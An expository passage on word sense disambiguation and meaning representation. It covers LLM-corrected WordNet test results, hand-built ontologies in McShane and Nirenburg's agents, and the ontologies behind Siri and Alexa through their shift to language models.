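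Bad training labels had also made the older systems less accurate. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, the collection of about 226,000 labeled words on which most of those systems were trained, and its labels differed from the originals in 21 percent of cases. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing the systems' design. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original test labels, which no language model had altered. It rose by 12 to 18 points on words used in one of their less common senses and dropped slightly on words used in their most common sense. Training on the old labels had made these systems choose the most common sense too often.

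### People write the list, and a model chooses

Lexicographers decide which meanings exist and describe them, and the neural network supplies the knowledge needed to choose between them. Cyc's staff tried to write both the descriptions and this knowledge by hand. Cyc's program picked correctly from its own list only 57 percent of the time, though this figure is only roughly comparable with results on WordNet because the texts and lists differ.

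Anyone can read WordNet's four entries for "mouse" and object that a fifth is missing. They can also recompute a score or dispute a label, because Philippov and colleagues published the models' raw replies along with the lexicographers' choices and written reasons.

Checking the results depends on human judgment that is independent of the models. On the hard items, the three leading models agreed with one another much more often than with the lexicographers. One item mentioned a 180-page "negotiation text". All three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the activity or business of negotiating. Checking one of these models against another would therefore not have revealed an error on this item.

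The model replies only with a number, so readers still cannot see how it chose that sense. A developer can train a model to give reasons, as Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) did in *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*. Their small models learned to explain why one sense fits a sentence and the others do not. A larger model had written the training explanations for senses already labeled as correct, and two other language models gave a sample of these explanations high grades for accuracy and coherence. The grades show that the explanations were plausible, but not that they match the calculation behind a small model's choice.

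### Meanings that the list lacks

The score of 95.6 percent roughly measures what the household section called accuracy when the right meaning is listed, because the review removed items for which the lexicographers could find no suitable sense. Philippov and colleagues describe all 56 removed items as unanswerable in their list of contributions, but according to their detailed counts, the items were removed for two different reasons. For 27 items, at least two lexicographers said they could not answer, and for the other 29, no two lexicographers agreed on a sense.

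Most of the "cannot answer" responses concerned gaps in WordNet. One sentence expressed the wish that political leaders were "mute", meaning that they would choose to keep quiet, but WordNet listed only the inability to speak because of hereditary deafness. In a text about software, an "input field" was a box for typing, but the only senses listed for "input" were a component of production and an electronic signal. The phrase "even as", meaning "at the same time as", had no entry, so no sense of "even" alone could be right. In a few other items, the source text was defective. For example, the word "points" in a remark by Nicolas Sarkozy corresponded to nothing in the French, and a translator had apparently added it.

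Putting the 27 items back and counting them as failures would lower GPT-5.5's score to about 95.1 percent, and putting back all 56 would lower it to 94.5 percent. Either change is much smaller than the gap in Cyc's 2006 test, where the right concept was missing for more than a quarter of the ambiguous terms.

But 27 is probably an undercount, because the lexicographers saw an item only if GPT-5.5's answer differed from its label. If the right sense was missing and the original annotator and the model both chose the same nearest substitute, the lexicographers never saw the item. They also differed in how readily they rejected a list of senses. At least one of them declined to answer on 77 items, but all three did so on only five.

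The test is also a limited guide to how well such a model would interpret instructions, because it has no "none of these" option. A model that detected the gap in the sense list for "mute" would still have had to return a number, as the household program did after its author deleted MOUSE-DEVICE. A better test would delete the correct sense from some lists, add a "none of these" option to all of them, and count how often the model chose that option correctly.

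Researchers working with FrameNet, another hand-built lexicon, had already seen how leaving out cases the lexicon doesn't cover affects a score. FrameNet describes types of situations, called frames, and the roles people and things play in them. The frame for buying has a buyer, a seller, goods and money, and lists words that indicate it, such as "buy". A program must work out which frame a word belongs to and which parts of the sentence fill the roles. For an instruction such as "Put the mouse away", the roles would include the thing moved and the place where it goes, so a program can also use the frame to identify what the speaker left unspecified.

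Palmer and Sporleder (2010), in *Evaluating FrameNet-style semantic parsing*, objected to the usual claim that such programs were at least 80 percent accurate. Researchers had typically obtained those figures on hand-picked words for which they had training examples. Palmer and Sporleder tested the programs on whole documents, where they also have to deal with whatever FrameNet lacks.

### Whether a complete list could exist

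Adam Kilgarriff, a British computational linguist who worked on dictionaries, rejected the assumption behind talk of missing senses, that a complete list is possible. In *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* (1997), he argued that a set of senses is only defined relative to some human purpose. His simplest evidence was that dictionaries very often divide the same word differently. Their editors write for particular readers, such as people settling a dispute about what a word means, and he saw no reason to expect those divisions to suit a computer program. He titled another 1997 paper *I don't believe in word senses*, a blunter statement of the same conclusion.

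The lexicographers' disagreements in 2026 support him. To measure agreement, Philippov and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects the rate at which people agree for the rate that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of answers that match, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On the 363 disputed items, pairs of the three lexicographers' answers matched about 54 percent of the time. Because the calculation pooled the senses of all the words, it put chance agreement below 2 percent and gave a kappa of 0.537. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5 percent of the items.

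In many of these disagreements, the sentence did not contain enough information to choose between the senses. WordNet has separate senses of "say" for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring an opinion. One item quoted a scientist, and the lexicographers could not tell whether he had spoken or written the words.

One reply to Kilgarriff is to keep the list but make it coarser. Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into broader groups and scored the same answers again.

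| Measure | WordNet's senses | Broader groups |
|---|---|---|
| All three lexicographers agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.537 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.5 correct on hard items | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 correct on hard items | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro correct on hard items | 64.8% | 86.6% |

The first two rows cover all 363 disputed items, and the other rows cover the 307 that kept a label. Some improvement was inevitable, since merging senses can only turn disagreements into agreements. Philippov and colleagues therefore also merged senses at random a thousand times, using groups of the same sizes. Random merging raised the models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, about half the gain from the real groups. The real groups had removed distinctions that both people and models found hard to apply.

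The broader groups came from Glite, which employs most of the researchers and is building a commercial dictionary for language learners. The researchers disclose this interest and repeated the test with three public groupings. Those also raised agreement and accuracy, but to 78 to 81 percent on the hard items, compared with 87 percent for Glite's groups. A stricter version of kappa, which allows for the length of each word's list, rose from 0.43 to 0.60 under Glite's groups. The general finding is therefore sound, but the largest figures depend on how Glite divides words. The results also support much of Kilgarriff's argument. Even with the broader groups, three professionals failed to agree on more than a third of the hard items, although these made up only about 7 percent of the test.

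Other researchers have asked people to rate how well each sense fits instead of choosing one. According to Philippov and colleagues, this work found that people judge senses to fit to varying degrees, and that the uses of some words fall into clear groups more readily than those of others. Ratings describe the data better, but a robot told to move "the mouse" still has to act on one sense of the word.

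Kilgarriff's own argument suggests a better answer for instructions. He expected the lexicons of working programs to contain only the senses and distinctions that the application needed. In a household, a mouse that is an animal and a mouse that is a device belong in different places, which is reason enough to list them separately. A laboratory might also need to separate breeding mice from mice in an experiment, which WordNet puts under one sense. His objection is serious for a system that uses a general dictionary's list for every job, but it has much less force against a short list written for a known task.

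### Working without the list

Word sense induction derives a word's senses from text instead of taking them from a list chosen in advance. A program collects all the occurrences of a word in a body of text and sorts them into groups, which ideally correspond to meanings. A common method is to group occurrences for which a language model computes similar vectors.

Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested such programs on words sampled from SemCor. Earlier tests had used mostly words with many meanings, which hid how hard it is to discover whether a word is ambiguous at all. On their more natural sample, putting every occurrence of a word in a single group, as if the word had only one meaning, scored 74.4 out of 100. No program that worked without a dictionary beat that score, and their best program of this kind scored 74.0.

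Their measure helps explain why the rule is so hard to beat. For each occurrence, precision is the share of its group that has the same meaning, and recall is the share of all occurrences with that meaning that are in the group. The score combines the averages of the two. Suppose "mouse" occurs ten times, nine times for the device and once for the animal. The rule puts all ten in one group, which gives an average precision of 0.82 and perfect recall, for a score of 0.90. A program that correctly isolates the animal but splits the other nine into groups of five and four has perfect precision and an average recall of 0.56, for a lower score of 0.71.

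Methods did beat the rule for verbs, which tend to have more meanings. The best overall result, 76.0, came from a program that used Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, to tune its vectors, to supply example sentences that had to stay in the same group, and to decide how many groups each word should have. The program therefore still relied on lists of senses written by people. The correct groups also came from WordNet's senses, so a program that divided a word in some other sensible way lost points.

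Mosolova and colleagues also asked language models to do the sorting directly. On development data, GPT-4o scored 66.9, compared with 73.6 for the single-group rule. Two Llama models did worse and tended to stray from the task after about 300 examples. All three models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

A more direct approach is to ask a model which meanings a word has. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five language models to define ambiguous words without context. On average, the answers covered 66 to 77 percent of the broad meanings that WordNet lists, depending on the model. When asked to explain the words as if to a five-year-old, the models covered only 32 to 40 percent. GPT-4o mini, for example, defined "bat" as both the animal and the sports equipment, but its simplified answer gave only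 the animal. Reminding the models that some words have more than one meaning raised coverage again. A model that omits a meaning may therefore still be able to handle it, and asking for a list of meanings can't replace auditing the catalogue.

A third method is to let the model describe the meaning freely and then look for a matching entry. Michele Ciletti built such a program for Latin and Ancient Greek, whose own WordNets are incomplete, and describes it in *Inspicio* (2026). A language model first translates the sentence into English twice, once literally and once naturally. It then writes up to three definitions of the marked word and suggests up to five English equivalents. The program compares the definitions with the entries in an English WordNet and adds up the similarities, giving the first definition full weight, the second 75 percent and the third 50 percent. An entry gets a boost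 of 80 percent if it also contains one of the suggested English words.

The best version had the correct entry among its top 50 candidates for 96 percent of 150 examples. Something else still has to pick one of the 50, so this figure measures coverage, not correct choices. It shows that a model's free description usually leads to the right part of the catalogue, even when nobody has listed the Latin word's meanings.

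The program also saves the translations, definitions and scores, so a lexicographer who disagrees with the first candidate can see which definition or English word put it first. The lexicographer can trace the steps from the written definition to the WordNet entry, but cannot see why the model wrote that definition.

All the words in the 150 examples were verbs of perception, such as "see" and "hear". Ciletti chose them partly because WordNet covers them well, unlike culturally specific words such as the Latin "consul", which has no suitable entry. Although a model could easily define a Roman consul correctly, the program can return only WordNet entries. WordNet's entry for "consul" describes a modern diplomat, and that entry would get the boost for matching the English word.

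## Language agents built on ontological semantics

Choosing the correct WordNet entry for "mouse" gives a robot the speaker's meaning, but not an action to take. Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, build programs they call language-endowed intelligent agents. These are meant to get from a sentence to an action using one hand-built body of knowledge, and to explain in human terms how they interpreted the sentence. They are based on ontological semantics, a theory in which a program interprets a sentence by translating it into concepts from an ontology. The agent then stores and reasons with the translation rather than the original words.

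McShane and Nirenburg's 2021 book *Linguistics for the Age of AI* describes how the agents process language. According to Myrthe Reuver's 2022 review, the book's approach uses machine learning only to extend the knowledge bases. In *Agents in the Long Game of AI* (2024), McShane, Nirenburg and English present the approach as hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with hand-built knowledge.

### Concepts with graded constraints

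Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* that the ontology has about 9,000 concepts, with an average of 16 properties each, and took three decades to build. A separate lexicon links about 30,000 English word senses to the concepts. Cyc is far larger, but McShane, English and Nirenburg (2022) object in *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* that its "sea of assertions" is awkward to reason with. They also stress that in their own ontology a concept's meaning is the set of properties recorded for it, not the English word used as its name, so renaming SURGERY to CONCEPT-4071 would make no difference to the program.

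Concepts inherit properties, as in the household ontology, so anything an author adds under DEVICE has a limited usable life, is typically made of metal and can contain physical objects. The author can add properties and narrow or block the inherited ones.

The household ontology had one requirement and one preference for PUT-AWAY. McShane and Nirenburg's agents use up to three grades of constraint for each property, which they call *default* (the typical value), *sem* (the normal range) and *relaxable-to* (an unusual but acceptable value). Part of the entry for SURGERY looks like this:

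| Property | default | sem | relaxable-to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT (who does it) | SURGEON | PHYSICIAN | HUMAN |
| BENEFICIARY (who it is for) | MEDICAL-PATIENT | ANIMAL | |
| INSTRUMENT | | SCALPEL, SCISSORS, FORCEPS | |
| CAUSED-BY | | MEDICAL-DISEASE, INJURY | |

In "The surgeon just started the operation", "operation" could mean SURGERY or MILITARY-OPERATION. A surgeon is the typical agent of SURGERY, so the program prefers the medical reading. The looser grades of constraint also allow that reading when the agent is a ship's cook who has to remove a bullet, but this makes it hard to exclude in other cases. A general is human, so "The general started the operation" also satisfies the loosest constraint on SURGERY, and the program has to rely on the military reading being a better fit.

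Inherited constraints can rule out a reading. The lexicon links both "cook" and "bake" to PREPARE-FOOD, whose agent must be human and whose object must be food. The entry for "bake" narrows the object to baked goods and specifies an oven as the instrument. In the invented sentence "The sun baked the mud", the sun is not human and mud is not food, so the cooking sense violates both constraints. But a potato is not a baked good in the usual sense, so "He baked a potato" would need a looser constraint or a second entry, and whoever writes the constraint has to foresee such uses.

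### From a sentence to an action

McShane and Leon (2022), in *Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems*, work through the sentence "Tom secured a painting to the wall". The lexicon has a sense labeled fix-v2, which covers "fix", "attach", "fasten" and "secure" when a direct object and a phrase beginning with "to" follow the verb. This sense points to the concept FASTEN, whose agent must be a human and whose object must be a physical object. Tom and the painting satisfy both constraints. The program then writes a meaning representation, which in simplified form is:

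```
FASTEN-1
   AGENT         HUMAN-1     (Tom)
   THEME         PICTURE-1   (a painting)
   DESTINATION   WALL-1      (the wall)
   TIME          before the time of speaking
   from-sense    fix-v2
   word-num      1
```

The last two lines record which word produced the concept (counting from zero) and through which lexicon entry. Someone who thinks that Tom acquired the painting can find the exact entry to dispute. Unlike Cyc's trace in the example of the smiling parent, this record covers the step from word to concept, though not everything before it. Reuver notes that the agents use outside software, including Stanford's CoreNLP, to work out a sentence's grammar, and an ontology can't explain that software's mistakes.

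McShane, English and Nirenburg's paper follows the processing of one question, "Did you eat a cookie?", through to a response. A lexicon entry covers questions of the form "Did" plus subject plus verb and links the sentence to a concept for asking a yes-no question. The program builds an eating event with the hearer as the eater and a cookie as the thing eaten, then attaches an empty slot for whether the event happened.

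The ontology also records which events usually follow others. After any act of communication, the other person typically communicates something back, but may also do something else or just listen. The concept for requesting information does not inherit the option of just listening, because silence is an odd response to a question. The concept for yes-no questions further narrows the expected next event to an answer.

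An agent that receives the question can decide to answer positively and then choose an expression, such as "Yes", "Uh-huh" or a nod. An agent listening to two other people uses the same expectation to interpret the reply. "Yes" has several senses in the lexicon, and the agent selects the one that answers a yes-no question. That sense fills the empty slot, so the agent stores the fact that the person ate a cookie.

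An agent needs much less knowledge to listen than to answer. McShane and colleagues explain that an observing agent can manage with scriptlets, which are small pieces of knowledge about what tends to follow what. A participating agent also needs goals, plans and a detailed script of the activity to decide which answer to give.

### Using the situation, or asking

Constraints can't determine whether "Can you open the panel?" is a request or a question about ability, because the panel, the opening and the hearer are the same in both readings. The agents handle such cases in their fifth and last stage of processing, situational reasoning. As Reuver describes it, this stage uses the setting and the social roles of the people involved to judge which reading is more likely.

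After each stage, an agent checks whether its interpretation is "actionable", meaning good enough to act on, and stops if it is. According to Gallagher (2021), in *To Reach Human-Level Intelligence, AI Systems Must Truly Understand Language*, McShane and Nirenburg argue that stopping early models how people minimize effort and cope with uncertainty. It also fits Kilgarriff's view that a program should distinguish only the senses its task requires. The risk is that a wrong interpretation can look complete, as it did in the household program without MOUSE-DEVICE.

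An agent can ask for information that an instruction leaves out. *HARMONIC* (2024) describes a simulation in which a man named Danny asks a ground robot and a drone to find his lost keys in an apartment. "Find my keys" doesn't specify where to look, so the robots establish the search parameters through dialogue before they choose a plan and divide the work. On-screen panels show the robots' reasoning and their interpretations of what they see during the search. The developers planned to test the system on real robots in ship maintenance.

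### Words with no entry

An agent can use the same constraints that help it choose between known senses to give an unknown word a rough meaning. If a doctor says "I think you have achalasia" and the lexicon lacks "achalasia", the agent can guess that it is a kind of DISEASE. Similarly, when the agent reads "He baked a strudel for dessert", it creates a tentative entry that links "strudel" to BAKED-GOOD, because the main sense of "bake" takes a baked good as its object.

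This fixes part of the coverage problem. The agent has a candidate where a program with a fixed list would have none, and it can infer through inheritance that a strudel is food. But the entry contains nothing to distinguish a strudel from a loaf of bread, so if the agent were told to fetch the strudel from a bakery counter, everything on the counter would fit. The rough meaning of "achalasia" is likewise inadequate for treating a patient, since it includes neither the symptoms nor the organ affected (the esophagus).

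A missing sense of a known word is harder to notice than an unknown word because the program already has a meaning to choose. Nirenburg and colleagues report two such cases in a nine-sentence procedure for replacing a fuse on a ship. The language interpreter flagged six unknown words, including "fuse" and "holder", as well as "pull out" and "stores", in the sense of a supply depot. The lexicon had entries for "pull" and "store", but their meanings did not fit the surrounding text. Cyc's TextLearner had no comparable check in the 2006 test.

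However, the alarm goes off only when there is a mismatch. If MOUSE-DEVICE were deleted, "Put the mouse away" would not trigger it, because a person can pick up the animal too. Graded constraints probably make this worse, because each value relaxed to allow an unusual but correct use also allows some wrong senses without triggering the alarm.

### Learning an entry for "holder"

A fuller entry requires more evidence than one sentence, and the laboratory now gets much of it from language models. In the fuse experiment, Claude 4.5 worked with the ontology, the lexicon and 1,780 meaning representations that people had checked. For "Insert the fuse into the holder", it proceeded as follows:

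1. It looked for a concept called HOLDER and found none.
2. It listed similar words and looked up their concepts. "Receptacle" led to CONTAINER, "socket" to ELECTRICAL-SOCKET, and "bracket" and "clip" to FASTENER.
3. It took from the interpreted sentence that a holder is something into which a person can insert a fuse. In the ontology, the destination of such an action must be a physical object or a place.
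4. It chose CONTAINER and added that a holder is an instrument for holding.

The new entry then had to pass checks that the concept exists, that its properties support what the sentence implies, and that the added detail doesn't contradict anything inherited. The method also follows a "good-enough" principle, under which the system creates a new concept only if no existing one supports the inferences it needs. This keeps the ontology small and easier to maintain.

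The checks would catch an entry that made "holder" an event, but they are much weaker at choosing between reasonable candidates. Sockets and fasteners are also physical objects, so the constraint on the destination does not favor CONTAINER over either. A fuse holder also connects the fuse to the circuit, and a repair robot may need to know that before it touches one. The entry based on CONTAINER omits this, but one based on ELECTRICAL-SOCKET might have included it.

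If no existing concept will do, the system adds one. When its interpretation of a phrase such as "power panel" is vague, the interpreter joins the two nouns with a generic property, RELATED-TO, which triggers learning. To define ELECTRICAL-PANEL, the system placed it under DEVICE and looked for sentences about such panels. From a sentence about the fuses and circuit breakers "on the panel", it inferred that these are parts of the panel. That is correct, but the same reading of "on" would lead it to infer that dust on the panel is also a part. TextLearner could likewise learn something false from a misread word.

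Conversation could be another source of entries. Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane's *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue* sets out a vision of agents that keep learning by talking to people, but this vision is not yet evidence of how well the approach works.

### How well the agents understand

The published evaluations are small and hard to compare with other results. In their 2021 book, McShane and Nirenburg reject the usual method of scoring a program against examples that people have labeled in advance, arguing that scores on separate tasks do not carry over to real use. According to Reuver, they instead ran six evaluations of particular problems, such as noun compounds and omitted verb phrases, and analyzed the errors in detail. In two further evaluations, the agent processed whole sentences through every stage except situational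 reasoning and reportedly produced "quite a number" of correct meaning representations.

Nobody can turn that phrase into an accuracy figure. Reuver objected that these practices make it hard to compare the agent with similar systems, and that the book ignored neural methods that made fewer errors on many of the same tasks. McShane and Nirenburg have a point about test sets, since even the corrected WordNet test cannot show whether a model would notice a missing sense. But a set of instructions with the intended meanings written down beforehand would have shown how often the agent picks the right meaning. The evaluation also left out situational reasoning, the stage that handles ambiguities that constraints can't resolve.

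Nirenburg and colleagues call the fuse experiment a first step toward finding out what a language model can contribute to the lexicon and ontology. A well-formed entry for "holder" is useful, but it does not show that an agent using it will follow more instructions correctly.

### Explanation and the cost of knowledge

The main argument for these agents is therefore that they can explain their answers. Nirenburg and colleagues argue that a language model's account of its own answer is a rationalization produced afterward. When the model states something false, it has no knowledge base or reasoning trace where a person could find and fix the error. In an ontology, a person can find the faulty entry and correct it once, and every concept that inherits from it changes too.

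In 2022, McShane and colleagues made the stronger claim that machine learning handles words and not meanings. Their example was "Our local pool was closed because the filter was broken". They argued that to understand why "the filter" can appear without an earlier mention, a program needs the knowledge that pools have filters. Seeing "pool" and "filter" together in text would not help it with a cake and its icing. GPT-5.5's later WordNet score counts against this as a prediction about performance, since nobody had written such facts down for the model. The score doesn't affect the argument about explanation, which doesn't depend on which system is more accurate.

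The usual objection to hand-built knowledge is that there is too much to write. McShane and colleagues reply that this would be decisive only if knowledge about a subject had to be recorded completely or not at all. People don't learn that way, and a scriptlet stating that someone who picks up a hammer will probably hit a nail is useful without a full theory of carpentry. McShane and colleagues also argue that developers can record knowledge at the most general level possible, so that many concepts share it, and that machine learning required human labor too, because people had to label large collections of text. The argument about labeling is now much weaker, since current language models learn mostly from unlabeled text.

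Piecemeal work has been slow. The papers from 2022 reported about 9,000 concepts in the ontology and about 30,000 senses in the lexicon, the same rounded figures as in 2026. Nirenburg and colleagues now accept that manual work is a bottleneck and expect language models to remove it, as graphics processors removed the limits on neural network size. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues had already tried this with an earlier model, GPT-3.5, in *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Content-Centric Cognitive Agents Using LLMs* (2023). Their system marked each new entry as "learned" so that a person could inspect it later.

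This plan reintroduces the opacity of language models at an earlier stage. Nirenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the steps they give for "holder" are a reconstruction after the fact and may not match what Claude computed. They criticize language models' explanations in general for the same fault. People can still inspect the finished entry, and the researchers intend to replace more of the steps with ordinary program code. But under the 2026 procedure, the system sends an entry to a person only if it contradicts an inherited constraint, and accepts the rest automatically. An agent could therefore explain its reading of an instruction by citing an entry that no person had checked.

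## Voice assistants: from written command ontologies to language models

Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa brought hand-written ontologies into everyday use. People asked for songs, taxis and restaurant tables in their own words, and the assistant had to match each request to an action its designers had provided.

An independent company first released Siri in February 2010, and two of its founders gave a talk that month titled "Siri: An Ontology-driven Application for the Masses". According to Ontolog Forum's *Ontolog Invited Speaker Presentation* (2010), Siri grew out of CALO, a five-year project on software assistants that involved 25 research organizations and $150 million from DARPA, which also funded Cyc's TextLearner. Adam Cheyer, one of the speakers, had been CALO's chief architect. CALO's components were written in eleven programming languages, which made it too complex for a single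 developer to use. Cheyer also worked on a simpler framework called Active with Didier Guzzoni and Charles Baur of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

### How an active ontology fills in a request

In an active ontology, the concepts do part of the processing, whereas an ordinary ontology is data that another program consults. *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies* (Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer, 2007) describes a network in which developers attach rules to each concept. Each rule runs an action when the stored facts satisfy its condition. An earlier paper, *Active*, introduced the idea with an assistant that helped mobile users find information online.

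The 2007 example is an assistant that arranges meetings by instant message. The top concept in its network is a meeting, which has a topic, a date, a location and one or more people. The lowest concepts, called sensors, contain rules that rate how likely a word is to match the concept. The date sensor turns "tomorrow morning" into a calendar date. The topic sensor has a rule that the word after "about" is probably the topic.

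Concepts higher up combine these ratings in two ways. A gathering node, such as the one for meetings, assembles its parts into a structured request. A selection node picks its best-rated child. In a larger assistant, a selection node at the top would select between scheduling a meeting and organizing a trip as the user's intended request.

This method doesn't need a list of senses for each word, because it chooses among the roles a word could have in a request. The rules are easy to read, but some can easily give wrong results. In "tomorrow at about noon", the rule for topics would make "noon" the topic of the meeting. A developer who saw this happen could find the rule and add an exception.

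To handle underspecified requests, Active also let developers mark each part of a request as optional or mandatory, and it asked the user for any mandatory part that was missing. If the location was mandatory and someone typed "schedule a meeting with john doe", the assistant would ask where. The concepts kept their contents between messages, so the user could answer with a fragment such as "tomorrow morning in room 302". The assistant also replied with a summary of what it had understood, so the user could catch a wrong interpretation without reading any rules. It contacted the other participants only after the organizer typed "do it" or something equivalent.

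An Apple patent, *Prioritizing selection criteria by automated assistant*, applies active ontologies to booking a restaurant table. It has a concept for a restaurant, with a name, a location and the cuisines served, and another for a meal event, with a time and a dining party of a certain size. Take the invented request "Book a table for four at a French place":

1. "French" is in a vocabulary of cuisines, so it fills the restaurant's cuisine.
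2. "Four" fills the size of the party.
3. A database supplies actual restaurants that match.
4. The reservation service requires a party size. If that value were missing, a general procedure for missing values would ask for it.

"For four" can also mean four o'clock. If the designer has made both the time and the party size mandatory, either interpretation leaves one of them empty, so the assistant has to ask for it. The user can tell from the question which meaning the assistant chose. "What time?" implies that it took "four" as the number of guests, and "How many people?" implies that it took "four" as the time. This works only because the request is incomplete. Given "Book a table for four at seven", an assistant that swapped the two numbers could fill both fields and ask nothing.

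Patents describe possible designs, so this one doesn't prove how Siri worked in detail. Guzzoni and Cheyer provide a personal link, as they are among the inventors named in another Apple patent, *Disambiguation Based on Active Input Elicitation by Intelligent Automated Assistant* (2014). Apple's published interface for restaurant apps also has a similar structure, with fixed fields for the guest and the number of people, and a field for special requests that can hold wishes no other field fits. Through a companion request, *INGetAvailableRestaurantReservationBookingsIntent*, the Maps app requests the available times for a party of a given size from the restaurant app.

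Guzzoni and colleagues reported no accuracy figure for the meeting assistant. They planned to collect feedback from users of other applications built with Active, including one for surgeons in an operating room.

### Alexa's attempt at a common language of meaning

Amazon's engineers started with a flatter structure, which caused problems as Alexa grew. Alexa assigned each request to one domain, such as music or shopping, then to an intent within it, and then picked out the details, called slots. Kollar, Berry and colleagues (2018) describe the problems in *The Alexa Meaning Representation Language*. "Order me an echo dot" and "order me a taxi" have almost the same wording but belong to different domains, so adding a feature could make an existing one less accurate. "Find me a restaurant near the sharks game" belongs to two domains at once. "Play Hunger Games" could mean an audiobook, a film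 or a soundtrack, but Alexa had to choose one. Outside developers also had to invent their own representations for each new skill (Amazon's name for a voice application).

Their replacement had two parts. The first was an ontology that extended schema.org, a public vocabulary used by more than 10 million websites. The ontology had a hierarchy of types with inherited properties, from broad types such as CREATIVEWORK down to MUSICRECORDING, and a hierarchy of actions. The second was the Alexa Meaning Representation Language, which represents a request as a graph with an action at the root and labeled links to the things involved.

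The gain shows in two requests that both begin with "turn on".

| Request | Old domain and intent | Action in the new graph | Type of thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "turn on the song thriller by michael jackson" | MusicApp, ListenMediaIntent | ACTIVATEACTION | MUSICRECORDING |
| "turn on the living room lights" | HomeAutomation, ActivateIntent | ACTIVATEACTION | LIGHTING |

Under the old scheme, the software had to learn "turn on" separately for music and for lights. The new scheme uses the same action for both and changes only the type of thing it applies to. The graph can also connect domains, for example by linking a restaurant's location to that of a sports event, and it can keep track of a person across requests. After "play songs by madonna", the "her" in "what's her address" refers to Madonna.

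The graph leaves some ambiguities open by design. "Thriller" is both an album and a song, so the people labeling the data tagged it in "play thriller" as MUSICCREATIVEWORK, the narrowest type that covers both. This label records what the words convey without guessing which one the user meant. Alexa still has to play something, so a later part of the system has to choose, and the graph doesn't specify how.

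Amazon's annotators labeled about 20,000 requests by hand at 40 an hour, or about 500 hours of work. Kollar and colleagues reported that automatic parsing was 78 percent accurate on full graphs. In *Multi-Task Learning For Parsing The Alexa Meaning Representation Language*, Perera, Chung and colleagues (2018) trained one neural network to predict both the old and the new representation, which lowered the error rate on full graphs by 3.56 percentage points compared with other methods. People still wrote the concepts, and a trained network matched sentences to them.

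The 78 percent figure measures agreement with the annotators' graphs, not whether the system did what the speaker wanted. A parser that returns MUSICCREATIVEWORK for "play thriller" matches the label, whichever version the speaker wanted to hear. The annotators could use only the ontology's concepts, which included NULLACTION for requests with no clear action, such as the single word "temperature". As in the household example, such labels can hide gaps in the ontology's coverage.

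### When the assistant had no matching action

A missing concept can produce several results for the user, the mildest of which is a web search. News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026) reports that the older Siri tended to fall back on one when people asked about their own appointments or hotel bookings. This is unhelpful, but the user can see that the assistant has not understood, as with a refusal.

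It is harder to spot when an assistant chooses the wrong skill. Suppose an assistant could place shopping orders but not book rides. "Order me a taxi" would fit the shopping pattern well, so the assistant might offer a toy taxi, making the same mistake as the household program without MOUSE-DEVICE.

An assistant can also ignore part of a request. Active's meeting assistant had sensors for people, topics, dates and places. If someone asked for a meeting "somewhere quiet", no sensor would detect "quiet", and the assistant could book a noisy room. The user's only warning would be the summary the assistant sent back, and people notice errors in a summary more easily than omissions.

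### Language models in front, declared actions behind

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa that uses language models, in February 2025. Apple presented a more capable Siri in June 2024, but in spring 2025 put it off for a year, according to MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems, Features Could Be Pushed to iOS 26.5* (2026). In January 2026, Apple and Google said in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models, according to News Anyway. Apple unveiled the new Siri on June 8, 2026, as part of iOS 27.

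The new Siri searches a person's messages, emails, notes and calendar. In News Anyway's trial of the first test version, it could answer "by when do I have to cancel the hotel reservation for a refund?" An assistant built on a written ontology would have needed a concept for refund deadlines and rules for finding one in an email. A language model can find the deadline in the text of the email without either.

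Carrying out an action is different because the assistant has to call a particular function in a particular app. For years, app developers used SiriKit for this, a framework in which Apple defined the kinds of request, including the restaurant booking with its fixed fields. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) reports that Apple has told developers to leave SiriKit within two to three years. Its replacement, App Intents, is the only way for apps to connect to the Gemini-based Siri. Developers use it to declare the actions that their own apps offer, so the catalogue no longer depends on Apple's choice of subjects. However, Siri may still interpret a request correctly and be unable to carry it out because no developer declared the action.

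An outsider can still audit part of the system, because the actions and their fields are declared in code, and a log of calls could show which action Siri chose and what it entered in each field. But a language model now maps the user's sentence to that action, so nobody can trace a misreading of a word such as "about" to a faulty written rule.

Several of the reported failures concern which component should handle a request. MacRumors, citing a February 2026 Bloomberg report, said an internal test version sometimes passed questions to ChatGPT that the new Siri could have answered. The test version also failed to process some requests properly and took too long over others. Velasco, citing the same report in *Apple's Big Siri Overhaul Reportedly Trips Up In Testing*, adds that Siri cut off people who spoke quickly.

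Siri had similar problems in iOS 27, where it still carried a beta label. *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27* ("Large-scale Siri failure in iOS 27"), from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, relays complaints from Macworld. When users asked about slang in an image, Siri sent the text to Apple's ordinary translation service, which handled it worse than a language model would have. A request to proofread could produce newly generated text instead of corrections. As in Alexa's old difficulty with domains, the system has a suitable component but uses another.

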